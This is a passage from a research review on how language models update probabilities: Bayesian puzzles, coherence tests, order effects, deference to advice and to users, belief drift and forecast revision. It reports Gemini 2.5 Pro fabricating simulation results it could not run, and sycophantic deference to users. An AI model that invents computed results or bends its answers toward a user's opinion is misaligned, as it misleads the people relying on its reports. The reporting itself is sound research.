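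Filbry and colleagues describe a similar check by Chen and coauthors in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (May 2026). Chen's team asked models for a prior over four fixed hypotheses and for the likelihoods, multiplied them, and measured how far the models' stated posteriors were from the result. They concluded that the models are not consistently Bayesian. A model could pass this kind of check and still have inaccurate beliefs. For example, a model that wrongly took otters for sea animals would pass if it made the same mistake throughout.

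In the protein world, the correct answer can be calculated independently of the model, because the prompt states the prior and all the probability distributions. The names and numbers are invented, so the model can't have memorized the solution. In one small example, four proteins are equally likely before a test measures an attribute of the unknown protein as −1.47. For a protein called Xylocorein, this attribute follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance is 0.81. The density at −1.47 is 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, a likelihood ratio of about 29. The other two proteins almost never produce such a value, so the correct posterior is 97% for Xylocorein.

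Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out two proteins but gave Xylocorein only 64% and Nebulase 36%. That implies an evidence weight of about 0.17 between those two. Edwards's participants said roughly 70% after seeing chips that favored one answer by about 30 to 1. The similarity may be a coincidence, because recent models without reasoning sometimes gave the right protein too much probability and sometimes too little.

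When Gemma reasoned first, it wrote out the density for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got 97%. This was typical of the recent models on problems with an exact formula. Most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or came from running out of space before finishing. The models also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

Without reasoning, all five models ended both tasks with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or tests. In the three models that could reason, reasoning brought the protein posteriors close to the exact ones, however many tests the models had run. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program on that task. Reasoning also helped all three models in 20 Questions, where Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

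Earlier systems avoided asking models to update. One of them, BED-LLM, asks the model only for individual likelihoods and does the rest in ordinary code. Filbry and colleagues found that three recent reasoning models did about as well when they handled the whole game themselves.

### When there is no formula

In the harder version of the protein world, attributes depend on one another and the tests are noisy. Calculating a likelihood requires averaging over every possible combination of hidden attributes, and no formula gives that average. The usual solution is a simulation that draws many random combinations and averages the results.

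The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem. The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated from the unrounded answers:

divergence = Σ exact probability × log(exact probability / model's probability)

The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and very large when the model gives almost no probability to something that is still quite likely. A probability of zero would make it infinite, so the researchers counted zeros as one in a million.

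| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |
| Divergence | 1.1 | 4.9 | less than 0.01 | 0 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it described the simulation and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. No later test could have raised those probabilities, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within two points of the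 reference on every protein.

The made-up simulation is especially dangerous because the reasoning looks sound and a reader would have to rerun the numbers to notice. But Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and made a rough calculation instead.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Before comparing models with Bayes' rule, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed more basic laws. They used the betting argument from the first section, under which anyone whose probabilities break these laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% probability that China would *not* do so. If it bet at those probabilities, it would pay $123 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100.

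Three models answered 30 sets of forecasting questions. Some sets paired an event with its negation, some described one event in two ways, and some used a series of thresholds. For example, Gemini gave Nvidia's share price a 90% chance of falling below $140 but an 80% chance of falling below $150, which is inconsistent because any price below $140 is also below $150. When each question had its own conversation, models broke the rules of probability in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

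The improvement may not reflect better forecasting, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can simply subtract it from 100% to answer the second question, whether or not 35% was a sensible forecast. The difference still matters to users, who may get conflicting forecasts from separate conversations.

The failure rates across conversations may also exaggerate the problem. The test counted a gap of one point the same as a gap of 50. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model might have given two different numbers even for identical questions. In one pair of questions treated as equivalent, one asked whether courts would "block" new restrictions on mail-in ballots and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 70% for the first and 60% for the second, which is reasonable because a court can block a rule temporarily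 without striking it down.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured such gaps by comparing a model's probability that a label applied to a text with its probability that the label did not apply. The test used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 29 points when they were read from the first token of the answer, and by 12 points when the model wrote them out. With the first-token method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the gap was only 6 points, but that was still about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce.

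GPT-5 gave more coherent probabilities than people on at least one set of questions. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave the model political questions that people had already answered. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. GPT-5 sometimes made this error too, but unlike some people, it never rated the combination as more likely than *both* of its parts. Its probabilities for an event and its negation almost always added to 100%.

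However, this study didn't test updating. A model could pass every test of this kind even if it never changed its probabilities in response to evidence.

### The same evidence in a different order

A jury should reach the same conclusion from the same independent evidence, whichever side goes first. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this with old criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A model acting as the court saw each trial's evidence in pieces over three rounds, with the evidence most favorable to conviction coming either first or last. By the third round, it had seen all the evidence in both versions.

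The models responded to stronger evidence with greater belief in guilt, but their judgments also depended partly on the order of the evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues' summary, Kossen and coauthors reported in 2024 that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and Chlon and coauthors concluded in 2026 that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders. If the correct answer is 70%, and a model's estimate is 60% with the evidence in one order and 80% in the other, the average is correct, but a user who asks once will get an answer that is ten points off. Agranov and Reshidi's human participants had a similar problem, giving too much weight to whatever came last.

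For trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues also estimated what a Bayesian court would believe. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these estimates, and small models' beliefs correlated more weakly. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that models update by the right amount, because a model that gave all evidence half its proper weight would still rank the cases correctly. The estimates are also uncertain because they rely on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how strong each piece of evidence was. Crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings, but their agreement doesn't establish the true likelihood ratios.

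### Stated likelihoods and ordinary evidence

*BayesBench* and the protein experiments found similar results for models that answer immediately, though they seem to disagree about whether models can update. Newer models also did badly without reasoning, so age can't fully explain why the *BayesBench* models failed. Larger models do better, but only to a limited extent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a score for how closely a model's updates follow the theorem, and Samanta and colleagues summarize the result as partial consistency that improves with scale. In their own coin task, larger models were better at identifying which conclusion the evidence supported but not reliably better at judging how much to update.

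Reasoning helps mainly because it lets a model write out the calculation. It seems to help less with deciding which evidence to look for. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* used a task that separated choosing evidence from combining it, and found that extended reasoning greatly improved how language models combined evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what to sample.

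The protein prompts supplied every distribution and specified how the measurements depended on one another. Ordinary evidence doesn't come with this information, so a model has to estimate it. Suppose a model reads a glowing reference for a job applicant who otherwise has a 50% chance of being good at the job. If good applicants get such letters ten times as often as bad ones, the correct posterior is 91%. A model that estimates the ratio as three will get 75%, even if its arithmetic is perfect. The model also has to recognize when two letters describe the same success, so that it doesn't count that success twice. The protein results don't show whether models can make these judgments.

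The experiments also prompted the model for a posterior every time. In an ordinary conversation, a user may mention a symptom or a change of plan without asking for a probability, and the model has to detect that this bears on an earlier response. A model that can calculate a posterior on request may not do so unprompted. It may also respond to what the user seems to want instead of to the evidence, which has to be tested separately.

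Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested more everyday reasoning in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They wrote 210 short inferences in plain English and asked 25 to 30 people how likely each conclusion was. People's answers varied widely, and none of the eight reasoning models tested reproduced that spread. A model that gives the same answer every time may be more accurate than people who disagree, or it may be consistently wrong. We can't tell which from this study, because the inferences don't state the likelihoods needed to calculate a Bayesian answer.

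## Do language models cling to earlier answers or give way too easily?

Many language models both cling to earlier answers and give way too easily. In a conversation, a model's earlier answers stay in its context along with any objections to them. Having an earlier answer in context can make the model more confident in that answer, even though it is not new evidence. An objection can also lower the model's confidence much more than it should.

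### The same question twice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and read its confidence from its token probabilities. Then they asked again, this time including an answer from another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, and its answer agreed with the first model's answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Replacing the answer left the model with no record of it, which researchers can't do with a person who has just given an answer.

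Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown.

To see how far contrary advice should move a model, suppose it is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's odds are 3 to 1. Such an adviser disagrees with a right answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time, so the new odds are

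3 × 0.3/0.7 = 9/7, or about 56%

The model should lose about 19 points of confidence and keep its answer. The last two columns of the table, which come from trials with the first answer hidden, show the actual change in confidence divided by the change that Bayes' rule required, so 1 is correct.

| Model | Changed answer after contrary advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer shown | Ratio for contrary advice | Ratio for supporting advice |
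|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | not measured | not measured |

The researchers had no access to o1-preview's token probabilities. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but didn't analyze it further because it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

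A ratio of 2.58 would take the model in the example from 75% to 27%. These ratios compare changes in percentage points, so they are not evidence weights. The same ratio of 2.58 implies an evidence weight of about 2.5 when the model starts at 75%, but only 1.9 when it starts at 95%.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B gave way too easily, even to worthless advice. A model should switch answers only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so an adviser that is right 50% of the time should never change its answer. Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%, respectively.

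Being asked the question again may explain part of GPT-4o's overreaction, perhaps because it implies that the first answer was wrong. When both its own answer and the adviser's were hidden, GPT-4o's confidence fell 15 points too low. Repetition doesn't explain Gemma 3 12B's behavior, because its confidence stayed almost exactly where it should in that condition.

The benchmark also assumes that the two models make independent errors, even though the prompt said they had learned from the same data. Shared errors would make the overreaction look worse. If both were right on 57.5% of questions, instead of the 52.5% that independence implies, the correct answer in the example would be 58%, so the model should have moved even less.

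### How one model can look both stubborn and yielding

Gemma 3 12B's confidence was 21 points too high on average when its first answer was visible and it received no advice, but 30 points too low when its first answer was hidden and it received contrary advice.

Suppose the model in the example sees its own answer and its confidence rises from 75% to 96%. The adviser then disagrees, and the model gives this advice 2.5 times its proper weight. Its confidence falls to 74%, so it keeps its answer and looks stubborn, because the benchmark is 56%. If its answer had been hidden, the same overreaction would have lowered its confidence from 75% to 27%, and it would have switched.

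The two errors can also cancel. When Gemma 3 27B was shown both its own answer and contrary advice, its average confidence was within one point of the benchmark. A researcher who tested only that condition might have concluded that the model updated almost perfectly. The advice influenced GPT-4o more than its own answer did, so its confidence was 25 points below the benchmark even when it was shown that answer.

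Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tended to stay consistent with its own earlier answers and wasn't just copying them. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they displayed a wrong answer as the model's own, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. When they attributed the displayed answer to another model, displaying it no longer made a difference. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

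A newer experiment, reported in Ni (2026), *Position Matters More Than Channel*, complicates this conclusion. Ni showed Qwen3.5-27B its own worked solutions to four-option exam questions before offering advice. A correct solution helped the model resist wrong advice, whether the prompt credited the solution to the model or to another participant. Unlike Kumaran and colleagues, who showed only the letter of the answer, Ni showed an argument, which can be persuasive regardless of who wrote it. The two studies also used different models.

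The model also kept more of its wrong answers when it could see its earlier solution. Given a note with the correct option, it corrected 23% of its wrong first answers, compared with 80% when it couldn't see the solution.

The effect of advice also depended on its position in the prompt, as with the order of evidence in the last section. Ni used questions that the model got wrong only about 1% of the time without advice. A note naming a wrong option raised the error rate to 11% when it came before the question, in the system message, and to 22% when it came after the options. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 67% when it came just before the question and 40% when it came after the options.

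These results may not apply to other recent models. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

A model can reasonably give some sources more weight than others. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) presented models with conflicting answers, one attributed to a human expert and the other to another language model. When a model changed its answer in response, it moved toward the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the set of questions. This preference makes sense if the experts are more reliable, but the prompt only labeled them as experts.

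### Beliefs that drift the way they already lean

A model might also become more certain of an opinion that nobody has challenged. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They fitted a line to the changes in belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + noise

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Under the martingale property, the average change is zero whatever the starting belief, so M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains five percentage points, on average, relative to one that starts at 30%. Someone who knew only the starting belief could then partly predict how the reasoning would change it. The researchers call this belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move further toward the answer it already favored.

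The study covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. With step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a research paper, and 0.103 on opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long answer.

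A prompt telling the models to consider that they might be wrong hardly changed the average score. Debate seemed to help more, since none of the 18 scores was statistically distinguishable from zero when a model argued with a copy of itself about forecasting questions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, showed the least entrenchment.

On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. By Brier score, those with a score of zero did slightly better than always saying 50%, and those with a score of 0.04 did worse. This link is a correlation across set-ups, so something else about a model or prompt could cause both the nonzero scores and the poor accuracy, although He and colleagues describe the link as causal. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate it for paper acceptance, and the Reddit opinions have no known right answers to check.

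### What else could produce a slope?

Noise in the first report pushes the slope down. Suppose a model's beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and never change, but each report contains a separate random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. An unusually high first report is partly luck, so the next one tends to be lower. The slope is

−10² / (20² + 10²) = −0.2

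Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores, though it could hide some entrenchment.

The slope can be positive because the model started out underconfident. Suppose a model initially assigns 70% to claims that should be at 74% and 30% to claims that should be at 26%, then reaches the correct values by reasoning. The changes are +4 and −4 points, and the starting beliefs are 40 points apart, so the slope M is 8/40, or 0.2. The model appears entrenched even though its reasoning corrected its beliefs. Correcting an overconfident start would likewise produce a negative slope.

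On questions with known outcomes, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so overly cautious initial estimates may account for some of the slope. They probably don't account for all of it, because higher scores went with worse forecasts.

The way He and colleagues measured belief is a bigger concern. They had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and, after every step, state its own probability as an independent observer. Part of the slope may come from how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided argument. If it gives each step too little weight, its probability will keep moving in the same direction. The researchers consider judge bias very unlikely because ratings from other models and two people correlated strongly with GPT-4o's. But the ratings would also correlate if all the judges updated too slowly.

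A score of zero doesn't prove that a model updates well either, because a model that never updates would pass both this test and the movement test.

### Deferring to the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with a user's opinion more than it should. Early studies of sycophancy mostly counted how often models changed their answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) cites work by Sharma and coauthors, among others, showing that users can easily talk models out of their answers to questions with definite solutions. It also reports that models yield to a challenge more often when the user gives reasons, even wrong ones. Perez and coauthors found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can increase sycophancy.

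Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead, because a user's opinion may be good evidence. If a model is 60% sure and a user who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 27% and switch answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

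In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate deference from reasonable updating. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a particular country. Each prompt had three versions. One contained no opinion, one said that a named person believed in a certain outcome, and one presented that belief as the user's own ("I believe"). The difference between the last two is the extra influence an opinion has because it is the user's. The table gives average changes in log odds, and its last column shows what a belief of 50% would become under the extra influence alone.

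| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model gave extra weight to the user, but the last two gave very little. Some extra weight might be justified if users knew more about the case than strangers did, but there is no sign of that in these tasks.

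The researchers also calculated a Bayesian benchmark from each model's own prior and likelihoods. When a model's estimate was already above the benchmark, adding the user's opinion increased the error, as any further rise must. When the estimate was below, adding the opinion usually reduced the error. Across all cases, the average error rose for some models and fell for others. The benchmark left out the user's opinion, so even a justified response to that opinion counted as an error.

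### Taking the side of the person in the conversation

Samanta and colleagues used two further tasks in *BayesBench* to test whether taking part in a conversation biases a model. In one, seven models judged 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In some runs the model received the facts in stages, and in others a second model played the poster and revealed the same facts in conversation.

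Models rated the poster as less likely to be at fault when they were in conversation. This bias was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous, and it shrank in larger models as more evidence arrived. By the end, conversation had made the models less accurate when Reddit's voters blamed the poster and more accurate when they didn't. These effects roughly cancelled out for most models, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

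Models gave more reassurance to posters who blamed themselves and more sympathy to posters who defended themselves, but the final verdicts were about the same for both groups. The replies stayed in the conversation, where they could have influenced later judgments, as a displayed answer did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The study can't separate that influence from deference to the poster or from the effect of rewording the facts as conversation.

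The other task asked models how urgently a patient needed care. Even when the simulated patient reported symptoms accurately, conversation lowered the probability five of the seven models assigned to the correct level of urgency by 5 to 17 points. The two largest models showed no clear effect. An accurate patient isn't pushing for a particular answer, so deference probably doesn't explain the drop. Models also moved intermediate cases toward the extremes, rating 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

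### Long conversations

A model's views can also shift over a long conversation in which nobody disputes a particular answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found large shifts in GPT-5 after debates and attempts at persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' stated views could change without a matching change in behavior, and vice versa.

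A shift after reading may be justified, since the text may supply good evidence. To check, researchers could give a model essays that each argue one side of a different question, and tell it that they are one-sided. Strong essays should raise its confidence in the side they argue for, and weak ones should lower it, because a weak case suggests that there were no better arguments. If its confidence in those sides rises on average, it is giving the essays too much weight. *BeliefShift* (2026) is a benchmark designed to separate revisions based on evidence from drift caused by conversational pressure.

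Drift may not continue indefinitely. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models' outputs moved away from what their goals required over many turns, but the gap leveled off, and restating the goal reduced it. The study measured outputs rather than beliefs, and a view that has stopped drifting may still be far from what the evidence supports.

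## Do language models revise forecasts and outdated knowledge when news arrives?

The best AI forecasting systems now predict events about as accurately as top human forecasters. There is much less evidence that they revise their forecasts by the right amount when news arrives. In the most direct test, small models' forecasts mostly failed to move in the same direction as a human crowd's.

### Before and after the news

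In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can change their forecasts as they learn more. They kept yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. Whenever a user commented on a question, the researchers took the comment as a sign that something might have happened, searched for news from the week before the comment, and kept the article most similar to it. This gave them 1,613 pairs, each matching a question with a news item.

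Each model made two forecasts, one from a prompt that gave the date of the question and one from a prompt that gave the date of the article and a short news snippet. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's. They used the crowd as the benchmark instead of the final outcome because scoring against outcomes can penalize good updates. If a strong poll raises a candidate's chances from 30% to 40% and she then loses, a forecaster who raised their estimate after the poll was still right to do so.

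The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Each came in an ordinary version and a reasoning version released by DeepSeek. The table shows how often the change matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change).

| Model | Ordinary version, latest news item | Reasoning version, latest news item | Reasoning version, all news items so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24% | 25% | 26% |
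| Qwen 7B | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so even the best models did hardly better than chance. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models "often track the correct update direction" is therefore odd. The models did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast. The reasoning versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. A longer series of news items didn't help here either, and Llama's figure fell to 44%.

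In another variation, the researchers put the crowd's forecast in the prompt, but this made no measurable difference. That may be the clearest failure in the study, because a model could have matched the crowd's direction much more often just by following that forecast.

### What the test can and can't show

Yuan and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the models' shifts were much too small. Their main measure is the average squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, which is the same whether a shift is ten points too small or ten points too large.

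The researchers also rescaled the crowd's forecast P before making the comparison:

rescaled forecast = σ(log₂(2P))

Here σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability. The formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%, 90% into 70%, and 10% into 9%. If news moves the crowd from 50% to 90%, the rescaled move is only 20 points. A model that makes the same 40-point move is then 20 points too high, and it gets the same score as a model that doesn't move at all, which is 20 points too low.

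The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. If a headline moves the crowd from 42% to 45%, a model that agrees with both estimates may answer 4 each time, which counts as a miss because its answer didn't change.

Another finding was that the models were further from the crowd after the news than before it. This sounds like separate evidence that news made the models worse, but it mostly repeats the first result. Let g be the gap between the model and the crowd before the news, and let e be the error in the model's shift. The gap afterward is g + e, so the squared gap grows by

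(g + e)² − g² = e² + 2ge

If e is unrelated to g, the last term averages zero, and the squared gap grows by the average of e². For the reasoning version of Qwen 7B, the average of e² was 0.023 and the squared gap grew by 0.021. Any model whose shifts were imperfect in this way would have moved away from the crowd.

Automatically matching news to questions also makes it harder to compare models with the crowd, because the crowd reacted to everything that happened between the two dates, while a model in the main test saw one item. If ten developments moved the crowd from 30% to 60%, and the snippet covers one that deserves three points, a model that moves its forecast three points is right but looks unresponsive. The crowd's average may also have been slow to move. The developers hadn't disclosed when the models' training data ended, so some models' data may have included a question's outcome,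 which would be a good reason for those models to ignore the news.

Small models couldn't reliably tell which way a news item should move a forecast, and giving them more items didn't help. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on how much they shifted their forecasts, which remains uncertain. We can't infer much from these results about the far larger systems that now compete with human experts.

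### How good are current systems?

GPT-4.5 was the best model in 2025 on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. Its Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The gap had nearly closed by July 2026, when systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were all statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

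A system could be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters and still be less accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the figure was about 15%, which makes a real human lead more plausible. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every year.

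Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, though discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. Still, a human benchmark with minimal updating can't show whether machines update as well as people do.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots and scores each question by

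100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Metaculus reports an average of −20 for the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 for spring 2026. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the average is −0.26. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7% as much. The latest difference is easily small enough to be luck. Individual people still have an edge, though, since four of the ten professionals beat every single bot.

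In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), as the Cup neared its end, that the models had come close.

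Some of this accuracy may come from market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters on ForecastBench can receive the market's current price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. (The small models in EvolveCast had the opposite problem and made no use of the crowd's forecast.) *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results as of August 2026 and found that no forecaster clearly beat the price it was given, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copies a well-informed price can be accurate and up to date even if it is bad at judging the news itself, because traders have already adjusted the price to the news.

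### A forecaster that keeps notes

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that has to revise its forecast as it searches. The model starts with a question and, if available, a market price, then searches the web or looks up data for up to ten steps. At each step it rewrites a short record, called a belief state, containing a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The new record and the latest search result go into the context for the next step. Murphy runs the process five times and averages the forecasts.

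The tests covered 400 past forecasting problems from ForecastBench, dated after the models' training ended. Murphy filtered the search results by date, but a check still found later information in 1.5% of them. The score is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so someone who always says 50% gets 50. Murphy tested whether the record helped by removing it and letting the model keep only its searches and their results.

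| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The Gemini models gained mostly on market questions. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these, worse than the 81.5 it would have got by repeating the market price, so its research was making its forecasts worse. With the record it scored 84.2. The typical spread between separate runs on the same question also fell from 9 points to 3. Writing down a probability at each step may have kept the model from changing its forecast too much with every new search result, but Murphy notes that the record could also have led to better searches.

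Murphy also tested a version that kept only the latest record and search result. On the 92 questions for which all the runs finished, it scored 2.4 points higher than the version with the full history, though the difference could be due to chance. As in EvolveCast, there was no sign that having more past evidence helps.

A more orthodox version used Bayes' rule to update beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. This version added 0.5 to each rating and used the first divided by the second as the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 4 give 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which would raise a belief of 50% to 65%. But one search result often repeats what another has already shown, and the ratings are rough. The best version used an evidence weight of only 0.35, with which the same ratings would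 raise 50% to 56%.

On 80 questions, the orthodox version scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities and 70.4 for the system that updates in its own words. It scored below that system even though Murphy chose the evidence weight that worked best on those same questions. Bayes' rule worked well in the protein puzzles described earlier because the prompt stated the likelihoods, but here a model had to estimate them.

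On those 80 questions, the ECE was 0.083 for Murphy's system and 0.117 for the starting probabilities. Both figures are hard to interpret because the questions had only 154 outcomes in total. If the calculation used ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy could expect an ECE of up to about 0.06 from chance alone, and more if outcomes on the same question tend to go together. The system may be only slightly miscalibrated, but the sample is too small to tell.

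### One forecast, step by step

Murphy describes in detail one run in which a model forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after one search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found the executive order, learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and jumped to 65%. To justify moving from 5% to 65%, the new evidence would have to be about 35 times more probable if the site was going to make the change than if it wasn't. That seems like a lot, given that the order was already part of the question's background, so the 5% was probably too low.

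The model stayed at 65% for several searches and then submitted a forecast of 28%, though no new search result caused the drop. It had already seen signs that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, but it took those signs into account only when it was about to submit. The late update improved this run's forecast, because the site didn't change the name in time. The other four runs missed the point about the images altogether, and the five forecasts averaged 57%.

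Movement in this run adds up to 0.70, while uncertainty fell by only about 0.05. The two are equal on average when updating is correct, but a single run that Murphy picked as an illustration can't show that the system moves too much in general. Applying the test to all the runs would be informative, and it should be possible because the system records a probability at every step.

### Do accurate forecasts show good revision?

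Murphy's example suggests how a system can revise erratically and still do well after averaging. Most contests wouldn't reveal this because they score only the end result. In the Metaculus tournaments, bots have 90 minutes to forecast a question, and the score depends on the forecast that stands when the question closes. The tournaments don't test how a bot would revise its forecast if given news a month later.

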